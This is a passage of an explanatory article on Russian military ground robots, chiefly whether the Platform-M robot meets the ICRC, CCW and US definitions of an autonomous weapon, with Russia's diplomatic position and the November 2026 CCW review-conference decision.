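The share of the army's supply work that robots do is harder to establish. Российская газета wrote in October 2026 that they perform up to 90 percent of supply tasks in some sectors. A month later За рулем gave 60 to 95 percent of deliveries near the line of contact over the past year, depending on the sector. StateWatch puts their share of all logistics at about 0.2 percent. Part of the gap comes from counting different things. Most military cargo travels by rail and truck far behind the front, so robots could make most deliveries over the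 last few kilometres and still account for very little of the total.

That can't explain all of it. Internal Russian military documents that Ukrainska Pravda obtained give an average of 3 kilometres a week per robot, which the newspaper takes as a sign of work in rear areas. The Oryx project, which counts only losses with photographic or video evidence, had recorded at least 69 destroyed Russian ground robots against 247 Ukrainian ones. Losses are a crude measure of use, since an army that handles its robots better loses fewer. Still, the newspaper published these figures in May 2026, within the year that За рулем describes, and they are hard to reconcile with robots making most deliveries in every sector. Neither Russian publication gives a source for its percentages.

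Communication problems limit the new robots, as they did the old ones. Many Russian units steered their robots through Starlink, the American satellite internet service, until they lost access in February 2026. They went back to radio, which hills block and Ukrainian jammers disrupt. Some now use chains of repeaters or fibre-optic cable, and others send a small drone to escort the vehicle.

At Tsentr-2026, where paratroopers air-dropped the Kurier and Omich-2 robots, General Andrei Mordvichev of the Ground Forces told Putin that the army had worked out "a whole tactic" for robotic platforms, RIA Novosti reported. According to Petrov, both robots are meant to support assault groups. The Omich-2 carries more than 500 kilograms on a flat deck with room for up to four paratroopers, and airborne units had already tried it in the combat zone. Ukrainska Pravda published a photograph of one with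 a driver at the wheel and explained that, in isolated cases, Russian operators ride on the robot to get around the communication problem.

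## Does Platform-M count as an autonomous weapon?

Platform-M probably does not count as an autonomous weapon. The main working definitions exclude it if "automatic" means that the computer keeps the gun on a target a soldier has chosen, but include it if the robot can pick its own targets and fire. Under the wording that states agreed in Geneva in September 2026, a robot able to do the latter would count even if the army never switched that mode on.

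### The definitions, applied to each mode

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes autonomous weapons as systems that "select and engage" one or more targets "without human intervention". Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) similarly describes them as weapons that select and engage targets through sensor processing rather than human input.

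Neither description requires artificial intelligence. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) gives the example of Phalanx, an American naval gun that has searched for, tracked and fired at airborne threats without operator input since 1980. A Platform-M that shot at anything moving inside a fence could use simpler software than Phalanx, but its targets would be people.

The newest wording comes from paragraph 25 of the report adopted on 4 September 2026 by the experts who discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! commentary also by Aurel Sari, quotes this wording. The definition covers weapons and components operating together that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating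 the system".

Under one sub-paragraph, a weapon still counts as autonomous if soldiers set only a category of targets or the characteristics of one, but not if they determine the specific target or group of targets. Shortly before the adoption, the chair explained that a specific group means something like a particular formation the soldiers have identified. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, he added that a class of targets within which the machine makes its own choice is not a specific group.

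The US Defense Department has a separate term, "semi-autonomous", for a weapon "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The table applies the definitions to the possible meanings of Platform-M's "automatic" mode.

| What "automatic" might mean | ICRC | CCW paragraph 25 | US directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A soldier marks the target, the computer tracks it, and either of them fires | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
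| The computer proposes a target and cannot fire until a soldier approves | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Probably semi-autonomous |
| The computer picks the target and fires | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| The robot has that last mode, but the army keeps it off | Unclear | Autonomous | Probably autonomous |

The last row matters because the Russian phrase describes a machine with more than one mode. The chair said that the whole paragraph depends on a weapon's capability, not its purpose or primary function. India wanted to replace "can" with "designed to", but the group did not adopt the change. A Platform-M with target-selection software installed would therefore count as autonomous even during a drill in which a soldier fired every shot. The ICRC's wording describes what a weapon does, so a lawyer could argue that the same robot is autonomous only while its autonomous mode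 is running.

Approval can also mean only that the operator did not object. If the robot fires after ten seconds unless the operator objects, it can attack without any action from him, and paragraph 25 would probably cover it. Published accounts of Platform-M describe no such arrangement.

The target-picking program does not have to run on the robot either. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components. Sari argues that the later phrase, "operating together", is looser and could include a network of sensors whose parts change from one attack to the next. If the small Grusha drones at the Kaliningrad exercises had passed targets to Platform-M, and the robot had fired on those targets without a person stepping in, the drones and robot together could have formed an autonomous weapon, though nothing suggests that this happened.

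The classification affects a legal duty under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Sari argues that this duty applies to the actual person or object attacked, so nobody can fully meet it when switching on an autonomous weapon. If nobody were at the laptop, Platform-M's program would have to verify the target.

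### Platform-M in the literature

Few publications on autonomous weapons seem to mention Platform-M, and those that do add little evidence. One of them, The Diplomat's *Meet Russia's New Killer Robot*, was published in July 2015, after Russia showed the robot in Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The article calls the robot "remotely controlled", then states that its targeting works automatically without human assistance. It cites only "media reports" for the second claim.

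The same article quotes a description by the developer, the Progress institute, in which the weapons "can be guided", the robot "can carry out supportive tasks", and it can destroy targets under "automatic or semiautomatic control systems". "Supportive tasks" is almost certainly another mistranslation of the Russian verb for tracking. The phrase about automatic modes therefore has a named source and is at least six months older than the DefenseMirror item of January 2016. The developer's description does not include the words "without human assistance".

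Research institutes describe Platform-M more cautiously. A table in Chatham House's *Advanced military technology in Russia* (2021) lists it simply as a "Combat UGV" made by Progress. Chatham House credits the entry to earlier work co-written by Samuel Bendett, who is also an author of the Chatham House report, so the two sources are not independent. An undated paper from the American Foreign Policy Council describes Platform-M as a reconnaissance vehicle that the army was introducing through drills.

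Human Rights Watch, the Dutch peace organisation PAX and the Stockholm institute SIPRI do not appear to have published a report on Platform-M, though their longer documents may mention it in passing. Campaigners have had better examples, such as the ten systems in Kayser (2022), *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, written for the Stop Killer Robots campaign with PAX. These include the Kargu attack drone and a ground vehicle called the Robotic Combat Vehicle. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) credits the United States and other NATO countries with most of the notable recent work on ground robots.

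### Rules before the software, or after?

Supporters of early rules argue that rules will come too late if states wait for a proven autonomous weapon. In August 2026, Bangladesh told the expert group that delay could let technology overtake what states had already agreed, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

Platform-M already has most of the hardware it would need to operate autonomously. A programmer would have to write software to choose targets and fire, which a soldier does now, but the vehicle's exterior could stay the same. Manufacturers pursue such upgrades. The 2024 paper reports, for example, that Milrem has sought to make its THeMIS ground robot more autonomous so that it responds faster to threats.

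Software that can tell friend from foe is hard to write, as the lack of visible results from Marker suggests, but a program that fires at any movement would be far simpler. The simplest upgrade would therefore also be the most dangerous, which strengthens the case for early rules.

The opposing worry is that a definition based on what a machine might become would be too broad, because any remotely operated gun with a camera and a computer could become autonomous. That includes thousands of Russian and Ukrainian robots that soldiers now steer by hand. Czechia raised a related concern in the August debate, warning against accidentally broadening the text to cover defensive systems that must react within seconds, such as those that protect vehicles from incoming missiles. It also wanted to keep the distinction between people setting criteria in advance and people determining a specific target.

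Using the label "autonomous" loosely can also help propagandists, because it can make a weapon seem more frightening without adding evidence that it works. The 2024 paper's section on autonomous ground weapons includes a system whose weapons need human input before they fire. If a similar list included Platform-M because of the developer's description, it would credit Russia with an ability that Russian military authors did not claim in 2019.

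A rule on modifications would address much of both concerns. *Rolling text* (December 2025), a draft by the GGE on LAWS expert group, says states should review any change to an existing autonomous weapon that significantly affects how it identifies, selects and engages targets. As written, this applies to weapons that are already autonomous. If the rule also covered updates that make a remote-controlled weapon autonomous, today's Platform-M could stay outside the definition, and a version modified to be autonomous would need a review before use.

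### What an observer can and can't see

A rule that depends on who chooses the target would be hard to enforce from outside. An observer would see the same cameras, gun and antennas on Platform-M in every mode. Seeing the gun track someone would not reveal whether the operator or the robot chose the target. Radio traffic would show that a link is open, but not whether the operator is picking targets or only watching.

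Jamming the robot's control link is a better test. If the robot still attacks targets that nobody could have marked beforehand, its software must be choosing them. If it stops firing, the test reveals much less, because the army may have switched off the autonomous mode or set the gun to stop when the link is lost.

The decisive evidence is in the system's software and in any time-stamped record of the operator's commands. Governments are reluctant to disclose either. Before the September report was adopted, Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in it should be read as requiring states to share source code, proprietary technology or training data. The December draft left each state to investigate incidents through its internal mechanisms. Even a full inspection would cover only the software version installed that day.

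A definition based on capability makes the problem worse in one respect, because Russia could show that Platform-M falls outside it only by proving that no installed program can select a target and fire. A rule based on how the robot is used would need evidence about a particular attack, which a captured robot with intact records might provide.

### What Russia says in Geneva

The CCW works by consensus, so Russia's position there shows more in its papers and the wording it blocks than in votes. Gerald Mako's *No New Rules Needed* (Lieber Institute, 2026) summarises a Russian working paper of March 2024 and later statements. Russia holds that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and that no binding instrument is needed. It accepts that humans must remain responsible for lethal force, but says each state should decide the "forms and methods" of control, and rejects a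 common standard such as "meaningful human control". It also wants the discussion to stay in the CCW, and told a UN General Assembly committee in October 2025 that moving it elsewhere would be "counterproductive".

Russia defines control broadly enough that an officer can exercise it without approving each shot, by planning the mission, limiting the targets, area and time, and keeping the power to abort. On that view, Platform-M could be lawful in either mode. A sentry robot that chose its own targets would need a commander who had set its limits and could switch it off. Russia's diplomats have thus kept open the option of letting the robot choose its targets, though the army did not yet trust it to do so, according to the 2019 article by Dul'nev and Korablin.

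Russia also argues that well-designed autonomous weapons could spare civilians, because machines don't tire or panic. In response, Mako points to Ukraine, where Russian forces have used fibre-optic drones to hunt civilians even though the pilots control them in real time and can abort an attack. He reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025. His example undercuts Russia's claim that its safeguards ensure lawful use, and shows that keeping a human at the controls, as Platform-M apparently does, doesn't ensure it either.

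### The decision of 21 November 2026

Support for a treaty had grown well before the CCW's review conference met in November. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate in September 2025, and that more than 70 supported the expert group's text as a basis for negotiations a year later. At the conference, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

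Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. At about 2 a.m. on the last night, delegates were still considering a text to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

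States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but left its legal force undecided. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reported that experts have two years to draft the text. Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls the result a setback that gives Russia and the United States a veto. AFP's report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), is more hopeful. Both readings are fair, since the process now exists but any one government can stop it from producing binding rules.

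To cover a machine like Platform-M, the eventual text would have to specify whether a mode that is installed but unused counts. The chair gave a clear answer, but it was an oral statement about a working characterisation that states can still change.

Ireland warned that an operator's judgement about a target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon runs. If Platform-M really can stand guard for two days, a soldier could mark a group of armed men on Monday and the robot could fire on Tuesday, after they had surrendered. In August the chair added words about the moment of engagement to a draft so that it would address weapons that lie dormant in this way. A usable rule would need a time limit or a fresh human check before the robot fires.

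Whether an autonomous Platform-M would be legal could depend mostly on what it is permitted to target. In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature. If adopted, these rules would ban a Platform-M that fired its machine gun at people it had selected on its own, but might allow one that used Kornet missiles only against tanks.

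The rules would also have to cover what happens when the link to the operator fails. The December draft calls for autonomous weapons that people can deactivate in time, or that deactivate themselves. An operator who lost contact with Platform-M couldn't switch it off, so its gun would have to lock itself as soon as the link failed.
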